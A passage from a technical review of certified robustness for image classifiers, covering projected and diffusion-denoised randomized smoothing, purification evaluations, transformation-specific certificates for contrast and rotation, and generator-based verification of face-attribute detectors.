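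On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, certification time fell from 11.2 to 7.9 seconds per image. The average certified radius fell from 0.472 to 0.444 and accuracy from 80.8% to 77.6%. On ImageNet at the same noise level, the time fell from about 100 to 48 seconds, and the average radius fell from 0.654 to 0.532.

Zeng and colleagues' method adds little protection against off-manifold changes. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the encoder's output had at least ten times as many dimensions as the image, so it was not a low-dimensional description of natural images. The method certifies an ordinary ball around each input, and its encoder is designed to preserve distances. Unlimited protection along a direction requires discarding all the information along that direction.

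Another option is to add noise to the original image first and apply the nonlinear projection afterwards. The projection then counts as part of the base classifier, so the ordinary smoothing certificate remains valid for any fixed projection, even an extremely fragile one, as Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) note in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*. The order doesn't affect the vote when the projection is linear. Adding the noise first avoids the Lipschitz problem with nonlinear projections, but the proof then covers only a ball in pixel space.

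Khilji and colleagues show that discarding the noisy copies that look unnatural and counting votes among the rest can produce false certificates. Suppose nine out of ten noisy copies are discarded and one class gets 90% of the remaining votes. Only 9% of all the copies then support that class, while the smoothing proof assumes 90%. The share of copies kept can also change as the attacker alters the image.

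The usual formula remains valid if the accepted inputs form a convex set, meaning one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. A flat subspace is convex, unlike a curved manifold. Khilji and colleagues tested a published CIFAR-10 system that discards noisy copies on which the network is less than 90% confident. Under the system's own formula, 60% of the test images were correctly labelled and certified at radius 0.5. A valid calculation gave only 32%, compared with 39% when the system kept all the copies. In a separate search over 128 images, they confirmed 12 cases where the label changed inside the reported radius.

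### Several subspaces instead of one

A single subspace has to contain the images of every class. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, instead assume that each class lies near its own low-dimensional subspace. They first prove that robust classification requires some concentration of this kind. If a classifier has a robust error of at most η against ℓ2 changes of size ε, then for at least one class, a share of at least 1 − η of the inputs must lie in a set with volume at most

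C · e^(−nε)

where n is the input dimension and C is the volume of the region that the classifier assigns to that class.

The reason is that robustly classified inputs must be at least ε from the boundary of their class's region, and in high dimensions very little of a region's volume is that far inside. For example, in a ball of radius 1 in 784 dimensions, only 0.9⁷⁸⁴ ≈ 10⁻³⁶ of the volume is at least 0.1 from the boundary. Concentration alone doesn't guarantee that a robust classifier exists, because two classes could be concentrated in the same place. Pal and colleagues prove that one does exist if the classes are concentrated in sets that are also far apart, but in general the proof doesn't give a way to find it.

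For data near several subspaces, they do construct one. The classifier approximates an input x as a combination of a few training images, by solving

min over c and e of ‖c‖₁ + (λ/2)‖e‖₂², subject to x = Sc + e

The columns of S are the training images, c holds their weights, and e is the part of x that their weighted sum leaves out. The ℓ1 norm keeps most weights at zero. Solving a related geometric problem gives a set of "active" training images, which includes every image with a nonzero weight. The classifier can then return the most common label among the active images.

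The same images stay active throughout a polyhedron around x, so the label stays the same too. This polyhedron extends without limit in directions given by the active images, so adding more of an active image with a positive weight never changes the label. Unlike projected smoothing, this method can therefore certify very large changes along the subspace of a class. But the certificate can also protect a wrong answer, because an active image from another class could come to dominate the input without changing the label.

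Pal and colleagues compared the method with ordinary smoothing on MNIST, with each image scaled to have length 1. The smoothed network's certified accuracy fell below chance at a radius of about 0.06. They then attacked the smoothed network with changes confined to their own certified regions, and its accuracy fell below chance at a size of about 0.4. Their classifier keeps its labels under these attacks by construction, so the test shows that the regions contain changes that fool the smoothed network, not that either method is better overall. They also found attacks outside their polyhedra but inside the balls certified by smoothing.

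The proof assumes that the training images lie exactly on the subspaces. Pal and colleagues acknowledge that real datasets may not have this structure, and they leave curved manifolds to future work.

*CCAR* (2026) tries to create the structure by training a network to place each class in its own subspace of the learned features. A change to the features can then produce a wrong label only if its component in that class's subspace exceeds a certain margin. The guarantee applies to changes in the features, so extending it to pixel changes would require a limit on how far those changes can move the features.

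### Limits of a flat subspace

The projection keeps 450 components for CIFAR-10, while Haldar and colleagues estimate that the manifold has only 9 to 32 dimensions locally. The retained subspace therefore still contains more than 400 off-manifold directions at a typical image, and within that subspace the certificate covers a distance of only R. Keeping fewer components would remove some of these directions but would also blur the images.

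The discarded components can also contain evidence for the label. Projection onto 450 components removes all the faint features from which Prach and Lampert's network could label most CIFAR-10 images. The small loss of accuracy suggests that the retained components usually contain enough evidence for the label. But principal components minimise the average squared error over the training images, so a small, rare detail has almost no influence on them. If that detail is the only sign of a disease in a medical scan, projection may erase it, and the certificate then guarantees that the classifier will ignore it.

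This is a particular problem for valid inputs of a kind missing from the training set. A new kind of image may have distinctive features outside the retained subspace, and the projection will remove them, making the image look more familiar than it is.

Blind spots caused by lower contrast present the opposite problem, because the change lies almost entirely inside the retained subspace. Reducing contrast by 10% moves an image x by −0.1x, which lies mostly in the retained subspace if x does. If the pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image are typically 0.25 from mid-grey, the image has a length of 0.25 × √3072 ≈ 13.9. The contrast change then has a length of about 1.4, well beyond the typical certified radius of 0.5. Even if the label stays correct after this change, an attacker can add a small perturbation inside the subspace, where projection offers no extra protection.

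Projection may also help most against fine-grained changes, which smoothed networks already handle well, because these changes fall largely in the discarded components. The leading components, which projection keeps, mostly describe gradual changes across a photograph, for which Sun and colleagues found much smaller certified radii.

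## Can diffusion denoisers bring inputs back to the manifold with a guarantee?

A flat subspace fits a curved manifold poorly, but a nonlinear denoiser can follow the curves. Khilji and colleagues point out that the ordinary smoothing certificate stays valid if the system adds the Gaussian noise first and applies the nonlinear step afterwards. Diffusion models are a natural choice for that step because they are trained to remove Gaussian noise from images.

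Cohen and colleagues trained the classifier on noisy images. An alternative is to clean each noisy copy with a denoiser first, so the classifier only has to label images that look roughly natural.

### Diffusion denoised smoothing

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, combined a published diffusion model with a published classifier and retrained neither. During training, a diffusion model receives noisy images of the form

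xₜ = √αₜ · x + √(1 − αₜ) · ε

and learns to estimate the clean image x. Here ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1, and αₜ falls as the timestep t rises, so later timesteps have more noise. Certifying an image x then takes five steps:

1. Add Gaussian noise δ with standard deviation σ to x.
2. Find the timestep at which (1 − αₜ)/αₜ = σ², and multiply the noisy image by √αₜ.
3. Run the diffusion model once to estimate the clean image.
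4. Label the estimate with the ordinary classifier.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 many times, take the most common label, and calculate the certified radius from the vote as in ordinary smoothing.

The second step multiplies the noisy image x + δ by √αₜ to put it in the form the diffusion model takes as input. The noise then has standard deviation σ√αₜ, which equals √(1 − αₜ) at the chosen timestep. These models use pixel values from −1 to 1, so σ = 0.25 on the usual 0-to-1 scale becomes 0.5, and the matching αₜ is 1/(1 + 0.5²) = 0.8.

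On ImageNet, this method reached a certified accuracy of 71.1% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, compared with 57.0% for the best earlier method. The advantage disappears at large radii, which require more noise. At radius 3, the method certified 13.1%, compared with 23.4% for the best earlier method.

The many repetitions make the method slow. At the speeds Carlini and colleagues report, processing the 100,000 noisy copies of one CIFAR-10 image takes about two minutes, and processing the 10,000 copies of one ImageNet photograph takes about four hours.

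Generating an image usually takes hundreds of denoising steps, each of which adds a little fresh noise. For smoothing, Carlini and colleagues found that a single step usually works better. Single-step estimates were blurry but mostly faithful, while many-step images were sharper but often contained invented details that changed what the picture showed. A multi-step method that adds no fresh noise did better than either. At σ = 1 on CIFAR-10, it raised one standard classifier's accuracy on denoised images from 35.8% to 53.8%, but it needed 35 passes through the diffusion model for each copy.

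### Why a poor denoiser cannot invalidate the certificate

Smoothing adds the noise before the denoiser runs, so the denoiser and the ordinary classifier together count as the base classifier, and the smoothing proof requires no assumptions about it. A denoiser that turned every input into the same picture of a cat would produce large certificates that were valid but useless. If it produced unrecognisable images that the classifier labelled inconsistently, the vote would split, and smoothing would certify a small radius or abstain.

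A good denoiser enlarges the certified radius by increasing the share of votes for the right class. With σ = 0.5, raising that share from 70% to 95% increases the radius from 0.26 to 0.82. Salman and colleagues (2020) had already placed denoisers in front of ordinary classifiers, but they trained the denoisers themselves and certified only 33% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5. The proof was the same, so the later rise to 71.1% came from better networks, including a stronger classifier.

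Unlike projected smoothing, this method certifies no unlimited directions, even if the diffusion model removes most off-manifold changes in practice.

### What an ideal denoiser returns

Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *DensePure*, analysed what happens when a perfect diffusion model denoises an altered image xₐ in many random steps. They prove that the probability density of returning a particular image x is proportional to

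p(x) · exp(−‖x − xₐ‖² / 2σ²)

where p(x) is the density of the training distribution at x. The result is therefore likely to be an image that is both common and close to the input. An image with zero density never appears, so a perfect diffusion model always returns something from the distribution it learned.

To find which altered images recover their true class, Xiao and colleagues consider a denoiser that always returns the single most probable image. Take two images x₀ and x₀′ of different classes, at distance D from each other. If an attacker moves x₀ a distance s straight towards x₀′, this denoiser still prefers x₀ as long as

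s < D/2 + (σ²/D) · ln(p(x₀)/p(x₀′))

With D = 2, σ = 0.5 and equally common images, the limit is 1, halfway between them. If x₀ is 100 times rarer than x₀′, the limit falls to about 0.42. Protection therefore depends on both how common the true image is and how far away the other classes are.

This formula cannot certify real images because nobody knows their densities. Xiao and colleagues use ordinary smoothing for the certificates, but they denoise each noisy copy 40 times, with ten random steps each time, and take the most common label. More steps improved certified accuracy with this majority vote but reduced it when they denoised each copy only once. On ImageNet, certified accuracy was about 7 percentage points higher on average than with one-step denoising, but each noisy copy required 400 passes through the diffusion model.

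According to *DiffSmooth* (2023), one-step denoising approximates the average of all the images that the many-step process might return. If a noisy digit could be either a three or an eight, the average is a blurred mixture of the two that no one would write. One-step denoising can therefore return an off-manifold image even when the diffusion model has learned the manifold perfectly. *DiffSmooth* also proves that denoised images stay within a bounded distance of the original with high probability, and it proposes an additional smoothing step after denoising to bring the different results closer together.

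### Using the diffusion model as the classifier

A separate classifier may misclassify blurred or distorted estimates. *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) instead uses the diffusion model itself as the classifier. The model takes a class label as an additional input. To classify an image, they add noise at many levels, denoise each noisy copy once per class, and choose the class with the smallest average reconstruction error. By Bayes' rule, this approximates choosing the most probable class when all classes are equally common.

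Averaging over Gaussian noise limits how quickly the class probabilities can change as the image changes. Chen and colleagues use this to prove a Lipschitz bound that doesn't grow with the number of pixels. But the resulting certified radius cannot exceed 0.39, and in their tests it averaged 0.156.

Adding randomized smoothing gives larger certified radii, but the diffusion model must then classify images that are already noisy. It first estimates the clean image without a class label. It then adds more noise to the noisy image, denoises the result using each class label in turn, and picks the class whose results are closest to the first estimate. On 512 CIFAR-10 test images, this method certified 82.2% at radius 0.25, 70.7% at 0.5 and 54.5% at 0.75, with no training data beyond CIFAR-10.

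With ten classes and 1,000 noise levels, each noisy copy requires about 10,000 passes through the network. For ImageNet, Chen and colleagues quickly discarded the unlikely classes and used images reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. They certified 38.3% of images at radius 0.5, while the best earlier method in their comparison certified 31.5%.

### Denoising errors give the classifier unfamiliar inputs

Most systems still use a separate classifier, and the denoiser's mistakes become part of its input. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, derive the size of the error. Let ε be the noise actually added, on the scale with standard deviation 1, and ε̂ the diffusion model's estimate of it. Subtracting the estimated noise gives

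x̂ = x + √((1 − αₜ)/αₜ) · (ε − ε̂)

The square root equals σ, so the denoised image differs from the clean one by σ times the error in the noise estimate. On 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, Hedayatnia and colleagues found that this difference grew with σ, whether measured by ℓ2 distance or visual similarity. They call the resulting change in the classifier's inputs a covariate shift.

Carlini and colleagues had already noticed the problem. A classifier trained only on CIFAR-10 had a certified accuracy of 55.7% on test images at radius 0.5, compared with 63.0% for a larger classifier pretrained on other photographs. They thought the larger one handled denoised images better. Fine-tuning the smaller classifier on denoised training images raised its certified accuracy to 63.8%.

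Hedayatnia and colleagues argue that random noise rarely produces the worst denoising errors, so they search for noise that does. Writing f for the classifier and φ for its weights, they aim to solve

min over φ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ε of −log f_φ(x̂(ε))ᵧ ]

The inner maximum is too hard to compute exactly. In most of their experiments, they draw random noise, change it by one small gradient step that raises the classifier's loss, denoise the image, and train the classifier on the result. The procedure resembles adversarial training, except that the search changes the smoothing noise instead of the original image. The diffusion model stays fixed, so the method takes much less compute than training a better denoiser.

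This raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 42.8% to 46.6% at radius 1.0, and on ImageNet from 49% to 56% at radius 1.5, compared with fine-tuning on randomly chosen noise. The CIFAR-10 test used 500 images, so the gain is 19 images. The ImageNet test used only 100, so the gain is seven images, and each percentage has a standard error of about 5 points. The new method also did better at the other ImageNet radii, but those comparisons reuse the same 100 images.

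The table gives the best certified accuracy that each group reports at a given ℓ2 radius.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 0.5 | CIFAR-10, 1.0 | ImageNet, 0.5 | ImageNet, 1.5 | ImageNet, 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing without a denoiser (Cohen and colleagues) | 43.0% | 22.0% | 49.0% | 29.0% | 12.0% |
| One-step denoising (Carlini and colleagues) | 63.0% | 32.1% | 71.1% | 38.1% | 13.1% |
| The same, with a fine-tuned classifier | 65.5% | 36.4% | – | – | – |
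| Repeated denoising (Xiao and colleagues) | 64.6% | 37.4% | 77.8% | 54.6% | 25.8% |
| Diffusion classifier (Chen and colleagues) | 70.7% | 38.2% | – | – | – |
| Training on worst-case noise (Hedayatnia and colleagues) | 62.8% | 46.6% | 74% | 56% | 29% |

Small differences between the rows mean little because the groups used different classifiers, some pretrained on much larger image collections, and different samples of test images. For example, when Xiao and colleagues ran one-step denoising themselves, they certified 47.0% of ImageNet images at radius 1.5, almost 9 points more than Carlini and colleagues had reported. Even so, training the classifier on difficult noise gave about the same ImageNet results as repeated denoising, with one pass per noisy copy instead of 400.

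The search for difficult noise starts from training images, so it prepares the classifier for the denoising errors that occur around them. An input unlike those images could produce different kinds of errors.

### Purification without a certificate

Adversarial purification also cleans an input with a diffusion model before classifying it, but usually only once, without a vote or a proof. The best-known version is DiffPure (Nie et al., 2022). Its measured robustness depends entirely on the attacks used to test it, and the measurements have changed a great deal.

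In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Liu and Wei (2025) review CIFAR-10 results for diffusion purification. Nie and colleagues reported 70.64% accuracy under an attack that used approximate gradients. Accuracy was 46.84% in a later evaluation with full gradients and 16.8% in another that controlled the randomness.

Purification adds new noise every time, so an attacker who calculates a perturbation for one random seed has to use it against another. Liu and Wei found that the best perturbations for two seeds had an average correlation of 0.08. Averaging gradients over many seeds, the standard remedy, raised the correlation with the best perturbation to only 0.17.

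The attack and the test therefore used the same seed. On CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, accuracy under attack fell from 71.9% to 23.7%. On ImageNet, with a limit of 4/255, it fell from 63.7% to 29.5%. Averaging gradients without fixing the seed reduced accuracy only to about 59% on both datasets.

The fixed-seed test gives the attacker an unrealistic advantage, because a deployed system can draw random numbers that nobody can predict. Its results are closer to a worst case than to what an actual attacker would achieve. The higher figures may overstate robustness, because a better attack on the random system could lower them. Randomized smoothing avoids this dispute because its certificate bounds how far any attacker can shift the vote over all noise draws, however hard the gradients are to calculate.

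Liu and Wei also tested the common explanation that purification moves an attacked image back towards the original. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, the average ℓ2 distance to the original rose from 1.08 before purification to 3.64 after it. Hedayatnia and colleagues found that denoising brings noisy images closer to clean ones. The two results are compatible because the smoothing noise on a CIFAR-10 image at σ = 0.25 has an ℓ2 norm of about 14, so a denoiser can remove most of it and still leave an error larger than the attack.

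Liu and Wei found that purification with a fixed seed shrinks the differences between nearby inputs. When they added random perturbations with an average length of 1.00 to an image, the purified results were only 0.24 from their common centre. Stronger purification shrank the differences more and gave higher accuracy under fixed-seed attacks.

They explain this with a simple model in which the data follow a Gaussian distribution. A denoising step of size h multiplies a perturbation along a direction with variance s² by

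1 − h/s²

With h = 0.01, a perturbation keeps 99% of its length along a direction with variance 1, but only 20% along one with variance 0.0125. Purification therefore acts like a gentler projection, shrinking changes in directions where natural images vary little and preserving those in directions where they vary a lot. Liu and Wei assume that, for real images, the low-variance directions are the off-manifold ones. If so, attackers can still use changes along the manifold, as they can against projection.

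Research on uncertified purification has continued with *NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026), which adds much more noise than DiffPure and pulls each denoised image towards a random point at a chosen distance from the input. This is meant to keep the result close enough to the input to preserve its class, but not so close that it recreates the attacker's perturbation. On ImageNet, it reached 44.23% accuracy under AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255, about 2 points above the previous best, and took about one second per image.

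This figure may also be too high. The attacks in the evaluation averaged gradients over 20 random draws, and Liu and Wei found that such averaging poorly approximates the best attack. Nguyen and colleagues themselves conjecture that the extra noise helps by misleading attackers who rely on estimates from the diffusion model. If so, part of its effect is to make robustness harder to measure.

Their theorem does not certify robustness either, because it shows that the denoised image probably stays near the input, and an image near an attacked input can still have the wrong class. The theorem also gives a very weak guarantee that the denoised image keeps a minimum distance from the input. With 38 denoising steps, the guaranteed probability is only about 0.5%, and it applies only to minimum distances below about 0.005.

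### Denoising for other tasks

In *Beyond Classification*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2025) tested how much useful information denoising removes. They placed a diffusion model in front of DINOv2, a general-purpose image network, and used DINOv2's output for four tasks. The table shows results for the smallest DINOv2 model on unattacked images.

| Task | No denoising | Low noise | High noise |
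|---|---|---|---|
| Classification (accuracy) | 94.9% | 95.5% | 80.6% |
| Segmentation (overlap with the true outlines) | 79.3% | 79.0% | 61.3% |
| Image retrieval (average precision) | 84.5% | 83.8% | 62.0% |
| Depth estimation (error, lower is better) | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.79 |

Larger versions of the network lost about as much. High-noise denoising increased the largest version's depth error by 57%. In one example, the denoiser removed a boat from a photograph, and the segmentation map was empty.

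Low noise did little harm but gave poor protection. One attack reduced classification accuracy to 2.2% without even accounting for the denoiser. High noise withstood every attack that Belousov and colleagues tried, but they computed no certificates, and Liu and Wei's fixed-seed results give reason to doubt that stronger attacks would also fail.

### Inputs missing from the denoiser's training data

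A diffusion model learns from its training set which images are common. If the set lacks a valid kind of image, the model assigns such images low probability and tends to replace them with ones more like its training data.

In the earlier example, with D = 2 and σ = 0.5, the formula from Xiao and colleagues gives a limit of 0.42 on the changes a true image can undergo and still keep its class if it is 100 times rarer than its rival. If it is 10,000 times rarer, the limit becomes −0.15, so the ideal denoiser replaces the true image with its rival even when nobody has altered it. More noise makes the problem worse, because the effect of rarity grows with σ².

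The replacement may be harmless if the closest familiar image belongs to the same class. A diffusion model trained on ordinary MNIST might turn a digit with a grey background into the same digit on a black one. That would remove the blind spot that Zhang and colleagues found. But an unusual 7 could turn into a 1. If this happened to nearly every noisy copy, the wrong answer would receive a large certified radius.

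Adding more noise makes unfamiliar images harder to distinguish from familiar ones, which could bring them within the range the diffusion model handles well. But the noise also hides the evidence for their true class. The theory behind DiffPure shows that enough noise makes attacked and clean images alike, but Nguyen and colleagues point out that it doesn't guarantee that the denoised image keeps its original class.

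Real denoisers can also fail in ways that the ideal model does not predict. Carlini and colleagues trained one CIFAR-10 denoiser only on noise with σ = 0.25. A classifier correctly labelled 79.0% of the denoised images at that noise level, but only 16.2% at σ = 0.5 and 9.8% at σ = 1, which is no better than chance. Training on a wide range of noise levels raised these figures to 85.5%, 72.3% and 44.8%. This experiment shows sensitivity to unfamiliar noise, but it did not test unfamiliar kinds of images.

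Belousov and colleagues came closer to testing this when they applied a diffusion model trained only on ImageNet to indoor scenes, Oxford buildings and a separate collection of everyday photographs. The relative loss was largest for depth estimation on the indoor scenes, but that task also depends on fine geometric detail, which heavy noise would obscure in any photograph. To separate the effect of unfamiliar images from the effect of lost detail, one could keep the task and noise level fixed and compare a denoiser trained on indoor scenes with one that had never seen them. For a certified system, the comparison would also have to include the certified radii and the share of certified answers that are wrong.

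## Can certificates cover contrast, pose and other natural variation?

Blind spots contain valid inputs, so an ordinary change, such as fading ink or a turned head, can move an image into one. These changes often alter the pixels by far more than an ordinary certificate covers, but a single number can describe each change. Some certificates therefore cover a range of settings, such as brightness or angle, for a known transformation. Others cover a set of images that a generative model can produce.

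### Smoothing over a transformation

Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020), in *TSS*, short for transformation-specific smoothing, put the random noise on the settings of a transformation instead of on the pixels. To certify brightness, they make many copies of an image, add one random number to all the pixels of each copy, and let the base classifier vote. If that number has standard deviation σ and the top class wins a share p of the votes, the label stays the same for every brightness change smaller than

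σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.4, a vote of just over 84% certifies every change up to 0.4. The formula doesn't depend on the number of pixels, because the noise has only one dimension.

The proof works because brightness changes add up, so brightening by 0.1 and then by 0.2 is the same as brightening by 0.3. The attacker's change followed by the smoothing noise is therefore equivalent to shifted noise on the original image, and the vote on the original image limits how much that shift can change the result. Li and colleagues call a transformation resolvable if applying it twice always equals applying it once with some other setting. Contrast changes and Gaussian blur are also resolvable, as is translation if the software fills the exposed border by reflection.

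### A certificate for the contrast shift

The blind-spot attack by Zhang and colleagues first changes an image x to αx + β. With pixel values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, this becomes αx + m, where m = β + (1 − α)/2. Li and colleagues write the same change as e^k(x + b), with k = ln α and b = m/α. They draw k and b from independent Gaussian distributions with standard deviations σ and τ.

Contrast makes the calculation slightly harder because it also rescales brightness. If the attacker has already multiplied the image by 0.9, the brightness noise that follows is 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11 times as large relative to the faded image. The calculation therefore first converts the vote p at the original image into a lower bound for this wider noise. For α ≤ 1, the bound is

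p̃ = 2Φ(α · Φ⁻¹((1 + p)/2)) − 1

The label is then certain to survive the shift if

√((ln α / σ)² + (m / τ)²) < Φ⁻¹(p̃)

With σ = τ = 0.4, the left side is 0.36 for the mild shift from the blind-spot experiments, 0.9x + 0.10. A 90% vote gives p̃ ≈ 0.86 and a right side of 1.09, so the certificate holds. For the strongest shift, 0.7x + 0.30, the left side is 1.17. The certificate does not hold with a 90% vote, which gives a right side of only 0.68, but it does with a 99% vote, which raises the right side to 1.47.

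On MNIST, Li and colleagues certified 97.6% of test digits for contrast and brightness changes of up to 50%, a range that includes both shifts. The certificate proves that the shift alone cannot change the label, but the networks in the blind-spot experiments broke down only when an attacker also perturbed the pixels, so the blind-spot problem remains. Even an undefended MNIST network kept 93.2% accuracy when Li and colleagues searched for the most damaging contrast and brightness settings.

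The certificate is more useful on photographs. The same search, with changes of up to 40%, reduced an undefended CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 9.6%, while the smoothed network had a certified accuracy of 82.4%. The certificate still has a gap, because its proof allows pixel values above 1 or below 0, which a camera would cut off. Neither shift above pushes a pixel out of this range, but brightening a photograph by 0.4 usually would.

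### Why rotation and scaling need interpolation bounds

Rotating an image by 15° twice does not give the same pixels as rotating it once by 30°. The pixels of a rotated image fall between those of the original, so the software averages neighbouring values, and doing this twice blurs the image more. Rotation is therefore not resolvable, and *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) explains that this makes adding noise to the angle only a heuristic defence. Scaling has the same problem.

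Li and colleagues return to pixel noise and use it to cover the gaps between a finite set of angles:

1. Choose N evenly spaced angles and rotate the image to each of them.
2. Certify each rotated image by ordinary randomized smoothing, and call the smallest certified radius R.
3. Compute an upper bound M on the ℓ2 distance from the image at any angle in the range to the nearest of the N rotated images.
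4. If all N images have the same label and M is less than R, that label holds at every angle in the range.

Trying more angles cannot establish M, because the distance might peak between two of them. Li and colleagues therefore also bound how fast the squared distance can change with the angle. This rate is highest for images with sharp colour changes far from the centre, where pixels move farthest per degree. They measure the distance at n finer angles between each neighbouring pair and add a margin for what could happen in between. For a range of width w and a maximum rate L, the margin is

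L · w / ((N − 1)(n − 1))

The finer angles tighten M without requiring more votes, because this step does not involve the classifier. For CIFAR-10, with N = 556 and n = 200, computing M took less than two seconds per image. Collecting the votes makes the whole procedure much slower. It takes up to about 200 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 and between 200 and 2,000 seconds on ImageNet. The method also blacks out everything outside the largest centred circle, so the classifier cannot use the corners of the image.

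Another approach passes bounds on the rotated pixels through the network instead of taking a vote. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (2022) made this fast enough to use at every training step. Where each pixel moves and how much weight each neighbouring pixel gets depend only on the transformation and the image size, so a graphics processor can compute them in parallel.

The table gives the certified accuracies that Li and colleagues reported on 500 test images from each dataset, with the range of allowed changes in brackets.

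| Change | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 98.2% (±50%) | 87.0% (±40%) | 70.0% (±40%) |
| Contrast and brightness | 97.6% (±50%) | 82.4% (±40%) | 61.4% (±40%) |
| Translation | 99.6% (8 pixels) | 80.8% (20 pixels) | 50.0% (100 pixels) |
| Blur, translation, contrast and brightness, over smaller ranges | 90.2% | 58.2% | 32.8% |
| Rotation | 97.4% (±50°) | 63.6% (±30°) | 30.4% (±30°) |
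| Scaling | 97.2% (±30%) | 58.8% (±30%) | 26.4% (±30%) |

On ImageNet, the network smoothed to certify its robustness to rotation labelled only 46.2% of unaltered photographs correctly, compared with 74.4% for an undefended network. Under the strongest rotation attacks that Li and colleagues tried, the two networks had almost the same accuracy, 37.8% and 37.0%, so smoothing provided a proof but almost no gain in measured robustness.

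### Only the listed transformations

Zhang and colleagues object to training on shifted images because nobody can list every variation in advance. Their objection applies equally to these certificates, though researchers have extended them to more kinds of variation. *DeformRS* (2021) certifies deformations that move each pixel by its own amount, *GSmooth* (2022) aims to certify complex transformations that are not resolvable, and *General Lipschitz* (2023) covers combinations of resolvable ones.

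Certifying a combination of transformations takes much more computation when several of them need sampling. If scaling needed as many sample points as rotation, certifying both together on CIFAR-10 would take 556² ≈ 309,000 altered copies of each image, each with its own vote. Li and colleagues say their theory could cover all six of their transformations at once, but they mainly test one or two. They add that people can hardly recognise images after more than two transformations.

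Some of the benefit extends beyond the listed transformations, though without a proof. Li and colleagues trained a network to withstand blur, translation, and changes in contrast and brightness. It labelled 67.4% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under the most severe level of the standard image corruptions, compared with 53.9% for an undefended network.

Changes in pose are harder to specify than changes in contrast. Turning a car reveals surfaces that the original photograph does not show, so no formula applied to that photograph can produce the new one. *COMMIT* (2024) certifies multi-sensor vehicle detection systems for cases where the vehicle turns about its vertical axis or moves along the road. It samples positions and bounds the differences between them, much as Li and colleagues do for rotation. *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023) instead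 builds a model of each object from many photographs and renders it from new viewpoints. Most datasets lack the views this requires.

### A transformation and a pixel attack together

*A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) distinguishes a union of threat models, where the attacker may either rotate the image or perturb its pixels, from a composition, where the attacker may do both. Separate rotation and pixel certificates for the same image cover only the union, because the pixel certificate holds around the original image and not around the rotated one. The blind-spot attack is a composition of a contrast shift and a pixel perturbation.

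Li and colleagues do certify one composition: a rotation or scaling, then a brightness change of up to b₀, then any pixel perturbation with an ℓ2 size of up to r. They add both pixel noise, with standard deviation σ, and brightness noise, with standard deviation σ_b. The label holds if

R > √((M + r)² + (σ · b₀ / σ_b)²)

where R and M have the same meaning as for rotation alone. Suppose σ = 0.5, σ_b = 0.4, b₀ = 0.2 and M = 0.1. If every sampled image has at least a 90% vote, R is 0.64, and the certificate allows pixel perturbations of up to about 0.49.

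The published tests limited the pixel perturbation to a far smaller ℓ2 size, r = 0.05. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was 63.6% for rotations of up to 30°, 61.4% when brightness could also change by up to 20%, and 55.2% when the pixel perturbation was added. The corresponding figures on ImageNet were 30.4%, 26.8% and 26.6%. A perturbation of size 0.05 can change one pixel by about 13 of its 255 levels. The blind-spot attack on Wong and Kolter's MNIST network could change every pixel by 0.1, giving an ℓ2 size of up to 2.8, or 56 times the limit in these tests.

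These tests also left out contrast, but the theorem does not require the sampled transformation to be a rotation. One could sample contrast levels between 0.9 and 1 in steps of 0.001. MNIST images have length at most 28, so M would be at most 0.0005 × 28 = 0.014. Adding brightness changes of up to 0.10 would cover the shift 0.9x + 0.10 followed by a pixel attack. So the blind-spot combination could in principle be certified, at least for ℓ2 perturbations. Li and colleagues report no such test, and it is unclear how many digits would still be certified at r = 2.8.

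A joint certificate is most useful for shifts that have not happened yet. If a scanner has already produced a greyish digit, an ordinary pixel certificate for that digit is enough to rule out a further attack within its radius. A joint certificate proves in advance that this radius will be at least r anywhere in the listed range.

### Verification through a generator

There is no simple formula for how an image changes when a head turns, but a generative model can learn such changes from examples. The model converts a short list of numbers, called a latent code, into an image. Moving gradually from one code to another usually changes the image gradually and naturally. *Robustness Certification of Generative Models* (Mirman, Gehr and Vechev, 2020) used this property to certify a network that detects 40 attributes of faces, such as baldness.

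One method for certifying pose encodes a photograph of a face and its mirror image, then joins the two codes with a straight line. The points on this line decode to the same head at intermediate angles. A verifier then has to prove that an attribute detector's decision stays the same along the entire line, treating the decoder and the detector as one network.

Methods that pass convex sets through a network fail here because any convex set that contains two images also contains their pixel-by-pixel average. For two head positions, that average is a meaningless double exposure. Two such methods could prove nothing about a similar pair of networks for MNIST.

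Mirman and colleagues follow the line through the network. A linear layer keeps a straight line straight, and a ReLU bends it wherever a unit's input crosses zero. For example, if a unit's input runs from −1 to 1, the line splits into two straight pieces at the midpoint. The number of pieces can grow quickly from layer to layer, so the verifier replaces runs of short neighbouring pieces with a box that contains them. This makes the result less exact, but it remains correct. If pieces and boxes covering 60% of the line end up entirely on the correct side of the decision boundary, at least 60% of the generated images have the right attribute.

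For one turning head, they proved that at least 32 of the 40 attributes stayed the same at every angle. When they moved the code in a direction that adds a moustache, 30 attributes were provably stable, including "bald" and "young". The share of the line on which "no beard" was stable was between 83.522% and 83.528%. Each calculation for the turning head took less than 50 seconds, although the two networks together had almost 100,000 units.

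When a proof fails, either network could be the cause. The detector may be unreliable, or the decoder may really have drawn a beard along with the moustache. Mirman and colleagues therefore describe their result as a test of whether the two networks are consistent with each other.

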